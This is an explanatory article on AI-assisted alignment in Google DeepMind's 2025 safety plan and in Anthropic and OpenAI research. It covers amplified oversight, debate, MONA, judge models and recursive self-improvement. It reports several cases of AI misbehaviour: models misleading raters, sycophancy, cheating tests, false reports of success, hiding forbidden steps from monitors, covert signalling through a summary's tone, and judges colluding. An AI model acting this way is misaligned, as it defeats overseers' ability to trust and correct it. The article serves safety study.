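# AI-Assisted Alignment in the Safety Plans of Google DeepMind and Other Developers

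## Three kinds of help that AI can give to alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. Most of that work has relied on people to rate a model's answers, design tests for it and decide what the results mean. The companies that build the most capable systems expect to hand part of it to AI, an approach called AI-assisted alignment. Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have all published plans or experiments that use it. The approach ranges from a program that flags one mistake in one answer to a team of AI agents that runs experiments for days. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by writing and running code.

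### Training on human ratings, and where it fails

A language model is first trained to predict text from a huge body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it a helpful or honest assistant. Developers can write examples of ideal answers for it to imitate, but this is slow. Judging an answer usually takes less time than writing one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this. People compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. Because asking a person about every answer would cost too much, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

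*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of answer quality. The oracle reward is whether the answer is correct, as experts with unlimited time would decide. The human reward is the judgment of a rater who has a few minutes. The proxy reward is an inexpensive automatic imitation of that rater. Developers care about the oracle reward, but the algorithm optimizes the proxy reward. This does little harm while raters can tell good answers from bad, but once they can't, an answer that only looks right earns as much as one that is right. The model then scores well on a flawed training signal without doing what its designers wanted, which is called specification gaming.

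*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would take too long to check even one contract and rate it reliably.

A milder version of the problem has already reached the public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) puts part of the blame on a new reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI launched the update because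 results on the standard tests looked fine and early users seemed to like the model, although some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off.

It is much less clear whether the same thing happens with recruited raters who are trying to be accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this directly and found that after RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, while correctness barely changed. But ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, found serious bugs. In the reading-comprehension task, the reward model scored answers about a story without receiving the story. The model being trained received a version cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions had no answer in it. It had no way to learn to answer those questions correctly,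 so it learned to sound persuasive. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll rebuilt one of the setups with the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The argument for the effect is sound and there has been a real incident, but there is no good estimate of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

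### Judging aid, research assistant, researcher

AI could come to the rescue in three roles, which differ in how much a person still decides.

As a **judging aid**, AI helps an overseer, the person who judges whether an output is good or bad. It might point out a flaw or offer a second opinion, but the overseer makes the decision. This role requires relatively little of the model, which only has to notice things that the overseer would miss but can check. The model doesn't need to be trustworthy in general, at least as long as the overseer does check.

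People can stop checking for themselves when an AI helps them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. In one condition, raters first saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude model, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the questions that the AI got wrong, groups of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while groups with the AI's help were right 20.6% of the time. This comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop, but lower accuracy on these questions is especially bad for oversight, because they are the ones where a human check is most useful.

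As a **research assistant**, AI carries out a task that a person has specified, such as writing the code for an experiment, generating test scenarios, or reading transcripts for signs of deception. The person chooses the question and draws the conclusion. The model needs technical skill, and it needs to report honestly on what it did, which current models often fail to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A person can catch much of this when the task is what the paper calls crisp, meaning that experts agree on what counts as a correct result, as they do for a mathematical proof. A bad answer can pass review when the task is fuzzy, such as judging what an experiment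 implies about a model's future behaviour.

As a **researcher**, AI runs the project by deciding what to try, interpreting the results and picking the next step. This is fully automated alignment research. In the late stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people act like a funding body that reads the results of its grants and decides what to fund next. The AI therefore needs good research judgement as well as skill and honesty, and nobody can easily grade its judgement on these questions.

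An unreliable researcher does more damage than an unreliable assistant, because its conclusions feed into the decision to deploy the next model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even without sabotage. If developers train an agent on human approval of its research, the training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The agent can then make a case for its successor's safety that convinces every reviewer but is wrong. If the successor then vets the model after it, the error carries over into that assessment.

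### A critic, an auditor and an inventor of training methods

Some real systems fit these roles more easily than others. The simplest case is a critic model, a judging aid that reads code written by another model and points out bugs to a human rater. The rater can check the line in question, so a false alarm wastes only a minute or two. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters with such a critic caught more bugs than raters without one. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that this critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual humans, but that the human and the critic together did not outperform the critic alone. If that result holds more widely, keeping a person in the loop adds accountability but does not improve accuracy.

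Another example is an agent that audits other models for bad behaviour. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic uses, simulates multi-turn conversations in which a model is pressured to misbehave, to find out whether it does. This is mostly research assistance, because people decide which model to audit and why. But people leave many smaller decisions to the software. Bowkis and colleagues list several in automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses): which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what happened, and how to present the results. None of these looks like a big research decision, but together they determine what the audit can find.

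An audit can also count as a judging aid, depending on how people use its output. If an engineer reads the flagged conversations and decides for themselves, the auditor has done much the same job as the bug-finding critic, only at greater length. But the AI has done the judging if the audit's score goes straight into a release decision.

The hardest case to place is an agent that proposes and tests a new training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents at Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.8. They picked ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed the literature, chose a method, wrote it up, trained a small model with it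 for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. For each test it is

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means perfection. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so a method that failed to improve even one of the tests scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability, and they kept one test hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten failures.

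On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. This comparison favors the agents because their figure comes from the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers each submitted an idea and could not revise it. The best human proposal also came much closer to the agents' figure. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

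This case falls between the roles of research assistant and researcher. The agents chose the methods, and starting them from a human's idea did not improve their results, which suggests the role of a researcher. But people had chosen the failures, selected and validated the tests, and written the rules. Bowkis and colleagues would count most of that as the fuzzy part of the work.

That division of labour made the experiment possible. An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also depended on it. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adapting existing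 methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They also exploited loopholes, for instance by noticing that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. When the team tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

A Claude model monitoring the agents in the newer study also found cheating, in 2.4% of 1,601 records of their work. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated review. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents' bad intentions still tend to appear in their written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models. The experiment used models from the same family for inventing, auditing and monitoring.

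### Recursive self-improvement and safety frameworks

An agent that can search the literature, write training code and raise a safety score can also be used to raise other scores. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that this becomes a feedback loop, in which automated research yields more and better AI systems, which then do more research. Human safety work might not keep pace, which is one reason to automate it too.

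Many developers treat the same ability as a danger in their frontier safety frameworks. These published policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. They typically cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and several also cover AI research and development. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lists AI self-improvement as a separate category and, at the highest level, requires the company to halt further development until adequate safeguards exist.

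Developers who say AI can help with safety may mean any of the three roles. Google DeepMind's plan relies on AI as a judging aid, which it calls amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues favour automating alignment research where feasible, but to speed up the work "rather than as the primary aim". They contrast this with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which made automation central. Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing trials of AI as a researcher. In one trial, it had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on the ten chosen failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic writes that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude surpasses the best human alignment researchers.

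## Why Google DeepMind's 2025 approach calls for AI help

Google DeepMind published its safety plan in April 2025, and its safety team still stands by it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call the plan the best place to read their "overarching vision". The plan addresses the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues have in mind an AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

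Google DeepMind names four sources of risk in its 2025 approach: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by the AI, and harms from the way many people and systems interact. The plan covers the first two. Against misuse, the company tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Against misalignment, it has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals, which requires a reliable way to tell good behaviour from bad. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access, so that it can't do severe harm even if the training failed. AI helps with both, by assisting the overseer during training and by watching for suspicious behaviour afterwards.

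### Five assumptions about how AGI arrives

Shah and colleagues build the plan on five assumptions:

1. The current paradigm continues. Developers keep improving AI by adding computing power (compute) and data, and by finding algorithms that make better use of both.
2. There is no human ceiling. AI does not stop improving when it matches the best people.
3. Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.
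4. Progress could accelerate through recursive self-improvement.
5. Progress is approximately continuous. Gradual increases in compute, data and research effort don't cause huge sudden jumps in general ability.

The first and third assumptions determine what kind of plan this is. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's is technically feasible by 2030. Forecasts of when AI will match people vary widely and have been getting earlier. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047.

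If current methods might produce AGI within five years, a developer needs safety measures it can put in place quickly whenever they become necessary. Shah and colleagues call this an "anytime" approach. It favours techniques that fit into how companies already train models, and it leaves out slower research, such as mathematical theories of agents, that might give stronger guarantees. Shah and colleagues think this research is worth funding, but it might not be ready in time.

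Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 407* that he found nothing too surprising in Google DeepMind's plan and thought the company was tackling the problem much as its competitors were. He also pointed out that Anthropic expected very powerful systems sooner, by late 2026 or early 2027.

### Two reasons for AI help

One reason follows from the assumption that AI will not stop improving at human level, which Shah and colleagues support mainly with examples. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. With that gap, the program should win almost every game. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes more accurately than any scientist. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why AI would stop at human level and didn't find one, though they admit this evidence is somewhat anecdotal.

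As AI's abilities move further beyond those of people, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan can rely less on human overseers alone, especially when AI works much faster than people do. In amplified oversight, the plan uses AI to show the reasons behind an output so that a person can judge it.

The other reason is that AI progress may accelerate, which would leave people less time to notice and fix a new problem before the next model arrives. Shah and colleagues expect AI to start as a tool for safety researchers and then take over increasingly complex tasks. They think it will ultimately need to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They expect this handover to be risky, because people will have to make important decisions quickly and will need efficient ways to check the AI's research.

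These reasons call for different kinds of AI help. Because AI capabilities have no human ceiling, people will need help judging what AI systems do, even if progress never accelerates. Faster progress creates a need for AI that can assist with research and eventually do the research itself.

The continuity assumption is another reason Google DeepMind's approach calls for AI help. It allows Google DeepMind to test its measures on existing models and expect them to work on slightly better ones. But it only rules out large jumps in capabilities relative to the inputs, and AI research is itself an input. If the amount of automated research increases sharply, capabilities could improve greatly within a few months without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues reply that this jump would look less abrupt relative to the amount of thinking that goes into preparing for it. That is reassuring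 only if AI also does much of the thinking about safety.

### When research feeds on itself

To judge whether acceleration is plausible, Shah and colleagues use a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It describes how fast a technology improves:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, which one can think of as the amount of research it does with a given amount of compute. I is the research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace of progress. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort increases the pace. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

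Now suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of compute c. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips, so the effort I equals c · A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

If γ is 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation has efficiency reaching infinity at a finite date. No real technology can do this, so the model must break down at some point, but growth could become extremely fast before then. The condition γ > 1 is the same as λ > β, or r > 1, where r = λ/β is known as the returns to research. People call this case a software-only singularity because it needs no additional hardware.

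In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, which is above the threshold, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 50 weeks, the tenth takes about 27 weeks, and the first ten take about seven years altogether. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would take a little over 14 years.

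With the two values swapped, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The tenth takes 93 weeks, and the first ten take more than 13 years.

Suppose a safety team of fixed size needs 40 weeks to test for and deal with the problems each doubling brings. At first the team has ten weeks to spare. When r is 1.2, doublings take less than 40 weeks from the fifth one on, and by the tenth the team would have to work about one and a half times as fast to keep up. When r is 0.83, the team gains more spare time with every doubling. The 40-week figure is invented, and a real doubling could bring far more or far less work. But if r stays above 1, a team that works at a constant speed eventually falls behind, however large its initial lead.

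### How good are the estimates of r?

Nobody has a good direct measurement of r for frontier AI research, so Shah and colleagues use figures for other software from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

| Type of software | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Data on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 255 measurements |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | one average rate |
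| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | one average rate |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | one average rate |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | one average rate |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. The chess data are by far the best, because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much each new version improves and how many tests they run. The resulting estimate of r is a little below the threshold of 1, but the true value could easily be above it. For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

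All four of those medians are above 1, but Shah and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant. That is not quite right for the logic solvers, whose whole interval lies above 1, but I wouldn't conclude much from that exception.

Erdil and colleagues based the rate of progress behind it on a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

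The high estimates also have a more general weakness. Dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the effort gives a quick estimate of r. For chess, this quick estimate is 2.4, almost three times the result of the full analysis. The other fields have only one data point each, so their full estimates stay fairly close to the quick ones (for computer vision, 1.44 against 1.45) and might be too high for the same reason.

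The vision and reinforcement learning data also don't measure quite the right thing. The model requires an estimate of how much compute a finished AI system needs to do research. But as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, the vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI give the chess result the most weight and consider it weak evidence against a runaway.

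*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a different problem with estimates from AI research itself. Research effort and compute grew rapidly at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The transformer, for example, which is the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but relatively small ones when they don't. An estimate of r that credits all of these gains to research will be too high.

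Shah and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the growth model. In the model, thinking alone drives progress, but researchers also need compute to run experiments. Leaving this out makes the model too optimistic about growth. The model also holds the stock of compute fixed, which makes it too conservative because compute is likely to grow in practice.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress if thinking and experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. AI researchers might get around this by learning more from small experiments or by finding methods that need less compute. But growing compute could make progress very fast even without a software-only singularity. In the example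 where r is 0.83, if compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows five times as fast.

Experts disagree about how much AI will accelerate economic growth. Shah and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add no more than 0.9% to US GDP over ten years. The evidence supports their claim that acceleration is plausible and that a developer should prepare for it, but it doesn't show that acceleration is likely.

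### What the plan leaves for later

Shah and colleagues expect AI to do most safety work eventually, but their plan is "not primarily targeted" at an AI system that can conduct safety research, although they say developers could specialize it for this purpose. OpenAI's 2022 plan focused more or less on building such a system. Shah and colleagues consider their plan most similar to one Anthropic set out in 2023, but with much more emphasis on monitoring, security and robust training, which means training a model on a wider range of situations so that it also behaves well in new ones.

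This choice fits the anytime approach. A company can monitor its models and improve its training now, but a plan that needs a capable AI researcher can't start until there is one. The drawback is that the plan covers little of the later stage. Shah and colleagues say they don't cover the possibility that automated researchers will invent and implement new safety measures, and they postpone discussion of the new risks that superintelligence would bring.

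Google DeepMind describes how the later stage might begin. In a process it calls bootstrapping, AI systems that people have already aligned help to design and align their successors, and eventually do this better than people would. Only the first line of defence, aligning the model itself, makes this possible, because an aligned model will "try its best" to align the next one. Monitoring and access limits might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do good research, and people might not notice if it sabotaged work that is hard to verify. So people have to align at least one generation of models well enough, by methods that don't depend on automated researchers, before they can hand the work over.

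### Does AI speed up safety work as much?

The weakest premise in the plan is that AI will speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research. If it speeds up safety research less, AI help could leave safety further behind. Shah and colleagues expect "roughly similar rates" in the foreseeable future because both kinds of research involve many of the same tasks, such as writing code for experiments, creating datasets and building reward models. Their argument is reasonable for those tasks, but the tasks make up only part of the research.

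AI has advanced fastest on work that is easy to check. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that the best public models could complete some easily checked software tasks half the time, even when the tasks would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate for high reliability was much lower. Capability research contains plenty of easily checked work, because it is easy to measure whether a training method is cheaper or a program is faster. Safety research contains some too, including work on the ten failures for which Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise.

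Much of the rest is harder to check. Shah and Farquhar write that a project to evaluate a model's alignment is usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are very tractable, but it is unclear whether they matter for the worst risks. A test that works even on a model deliberately hiding its goals would be hugely important, but seems very intractable. AI is likely to speed up the audits first.

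A small difference in how much of capability and safety research AI can take over could have a large effect on their relative speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a collection of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Nobody knows what share of each field these tasks make up, but suppose for illustration that it is 10% of capability research and 30% of safety research, and that AI does everything else ten times as fast. A capability project that used to take 100 weeks would then take 19, while a safety project of the same length would take 37. Both would be much faster, but safety research would have lost almost half of its speed relative to capability research.

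AI could also help safety research more than capability research, because a shortage of compute for large experiments might slow capability research more than it slows safety work such as reading transcripts or checking arguments for flaws. Shah and colleagues accept that they can't predict which kind of research will benefit more in the long term. If capability research does, they suggest investing more in applying AI to safety, but they leave the details to future work because these depend on what future systems are good at.

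More investment would help if the problem were a shortage of AI labour, but it would do much less to speed up tasks that only people can do. In the example, the safety project would take 30 weeks even with infinitely fast AI, well over the 19 weeks for capabilities. To shorten the safety project further, AI would have to help people make the difficult judgements.

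## Amplified oversight and the standard it sets

Google DeepMind's main proposal for helping people with difficult judgements is amplified oversight. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an overseer's feedback on a single input to an AI system and the resulting output should be as good as that of a person who "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

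The goal of amplified oversight is a scaled-down version of informed oversight, limited to a single output. Under informed oversight, people would know everything an AI knew when it acted and would always be right about whether to endorse the result, so they could rule out misalignment altogether.

The reasons in the definition are those inside the AI or its training. They include habits the AI can't describe, much like a person's unconscious biases, but not facts the AI never had. Suppose an AI tells a joke about death to someone who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral. An overseer who understood all of the AI's reasons might still approve the joke, so even perfect amplified oversight wouldn't prevent every harmful output. Shah and colleagues count such an output as a mistake rather than misalignment.

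The definition is hard to test against because nobody can observe a person with unlimited time to reflect. Shah and Farquhar now describe the aim of amplified oversight more practically, as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Many researchers call this scalable oversight, and Shi and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent.

Amplified oversight addresses specification gaming, where a flawed training signal rewards the wrong behaviour, but not goal misgeneralization, where a model learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Even if overseers judged every piece of a model's code perfectly, the model might learn to get its code approved by any means rather than to write good code. Both goals lead to the same code during training, but to different behaviour later, for example when the model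 gains enough access to approve its own changes. Google DeepMind relies on robust training and monitoring to deal with goal misgeneralization.

### From demonstrations to debate

How much help an overseer needs depends on the task. If a program can check the answer, as with many maths problems, people don't need to judge it. If people can easily do the task, they can write examples for the model to imitate, as a lawyer could for a one-page lease. But examples don't show how much better one draft is than another.

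Human raters supply these comparisons, on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Asking for an explanation usually solves this, because explanations tend to be easier to check than to come up with, but it doesn't solve the problem of the several-thousand-page legal contract.

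AI critique shortens the lawyer's review. A critic model might point to a few lines that let a supplier cancel without notice, so the lawyer only has to decide whether those lines conflict with what the client wanted. But the lawyer might not be able to tell whether the critique is right. For example, a definition 900 pages earlier could make the clause harmless. The contract might also have flaws even if the critic finds none.

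Debate adds a reply to the critique. Two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's outputs, and a person judges the exchange. The other copy could therefore draw the lawyer's attention to that definition. This works only if it is harder to get away with a lie than to expose one, and researchers don't yet know when that holds. Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team nevertheless devotes most of its effort to debate.

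### Breaking a hard question into easier ones

Instead of having AI argue about a whole answer, people can use it to work through the parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification for tasks too large for one person to judge. Training repeats four steps:

1. A person splits a question into subquestions.
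2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that final answer directly.

At first the model can't help, so the person can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. A lawyer checking whether a contract exposes the client to unlimited liability might ask the model which clauses create liability and whether any others cap it. If every question splits into ten, four levels of splitting produce 10,000 simple questions, but the lawyer never has to combine more than ten answers at once.

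Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the questions, so the experiments don't show that people can do the same with messy real-world ones. Errors could also build up. If a conclusion depends on 100 answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

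Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, instead divides the judging among helper agents. Developers first use human ratings to train the helpers on tasks that people can judge. The helpers then help people rate a more capable agent, which can later help them rate the next one. For the contract, one helper might trace defined terms while another compares the payment clauses with the client's instructions.

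Shah and colleagues think the difficulty is deciding which simpler tasks to train the helpers on. The helpers also have to be trustworthy. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that to prevent deception, people would need tools for looking inside both the agents and their reward models.

### Learning from a flawed signal

In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers assume that the overseer's feedback will remain flawed but hope that a strong model will learn the right behaviour from it anyway. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued that this might work because a strong model may already be able to do the task, so the feedback only has to bring out that ability.

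Their experiments at OpenAI introduced the set-up that Anthropic's agents later worked on, including the score from 0 to 1. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90% and scores 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level model. An extra training objective that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most relevant to RLHF.

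Burns and colleagues warn that their test may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had been trained on many human-level answers before the experiment, but no one can supply superhuman answers to train a future model. Future models will also have learned a lot about how people behave, which could make human errors easier for them to imitate than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4.

Newer methods have done better, but not reliably. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) took the two best methods that Claude agents had found on chat data and applied them to maths and coding. The first recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding. The second recovered 75% on maths but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

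*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the strong model's errors. It concludes that the weak model needs to be good to begin with, and that too much training on the weak model's labels makes the strong model copy its mistakes. Shah and colleagues prefer debate because they are more hopeful about improving the feedback than about controlling what a model learns from bad feedback.

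### Removing the incentive for multi-step cheating

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) restricts what the model learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Amplified oversight widens that area by helping experts understand more strategies, and MONA keeps the model to strategies within it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step becomes more likely if it leads to reward at any later point. The model can therefore learn to set up a trick in one step that pays off several steps later, even if no person understands the connection. MONA trains each step only on

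immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is a prediction of how useful the step will be later on. The model can still learn long-term plans, but the training favours only those whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues had a Gemini model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model got high scores, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower during training but wrote better code, even though it received the same feedback on each step.

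In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality covertly through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never caught this.

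MONA prevented this, but the cheating returned when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made from the summary. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens next.

MONA can't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected outputs. It still needs an overseer who can judge single steps, and amplified oversight could help with that. MONA also discourages good moves that experts don't understand. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, baffled top players with a move that turned out to be excellent, and an overseer predicting its value would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider the risks of those systems too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

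It is also unclear how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a trained model's predictions, the best version still didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may not have had time to learn either the task or the cheating.

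Unlike these methods, automated alignment research produces findings rather than feedback for training. Amplified oversight would help a person decide whether to believe those findings.

### Cheaper judges for most cases

Even if debate works, it will cost too much to use on everything an AI does. Google DeepMind therefore wants judge models to handle most cases. These are cheaper AI systems that rate another AI's outputs during training or monitor them during use. A judge model can pass difficult cases to a more expensive system, but amplified oversight has to reach a verdict itself.

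Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A filter that takes little compute flags 99 of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 20,000 cases. A better judge model clears 99% of the harmless cases and keeps 97 of the harmful ones, which leaves about 300 for a debate or a human expert. These numbers are invented for illustration. The first filter needs to flag far more actions than are harmful because any harmful action it misses never reaches the later stages.

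The judges also need to recognize which cases they can't handle. Language models don't reliably report their own uncertainty, and a misaligned model might look for cases where a judge is confident but wrong. Training a model against a judge may also teach it to hide misbehavior from that judge rather than stop misbehaving. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking the finished model with techniques that weren't used to train it.

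The judge could also be misaligned and deliberately let another model's bad behaviour through. Shah and colleagues again suggest bootstrapping, with the previous, already aligned generation of AI judging the new one. This can pass alignment on but can't create it if it was missing at the start. Even an honest judge might be too weak to understand what a stronger model is doing.

Developers who aren't sure that a judge is aligned could choose a model too weak to collude, or test the judge with made-up examples of bad behaviour. A judge can only help another model misbehave undetected if it approves the bad behaviour almost every time, so tests have a good chance of exposing the judge. The tests can fail if the judge recognizes that the examples are made up, or if the two models use a rare feature as a signal and the tests don't include it. Rewording outputs before the judge sees them makes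 this coordination harder.

### Reasons that don't fit into words

Critique and debate both give the overseer reasons in words, but an AI may have reasons it can't express that way. A model that has read millions of contracts might rate one as risky because of a statistical pattern spread over hundreds of clauses. The definition requires the overseer to take that pattern into account, since it is one of the model's reasons, but a lawyer who only hears arguments can't do so. Ignoring every rating that comes without a good argument would discard some of the model's best judgements, and accepting such ratings on trust would not be real oversight.
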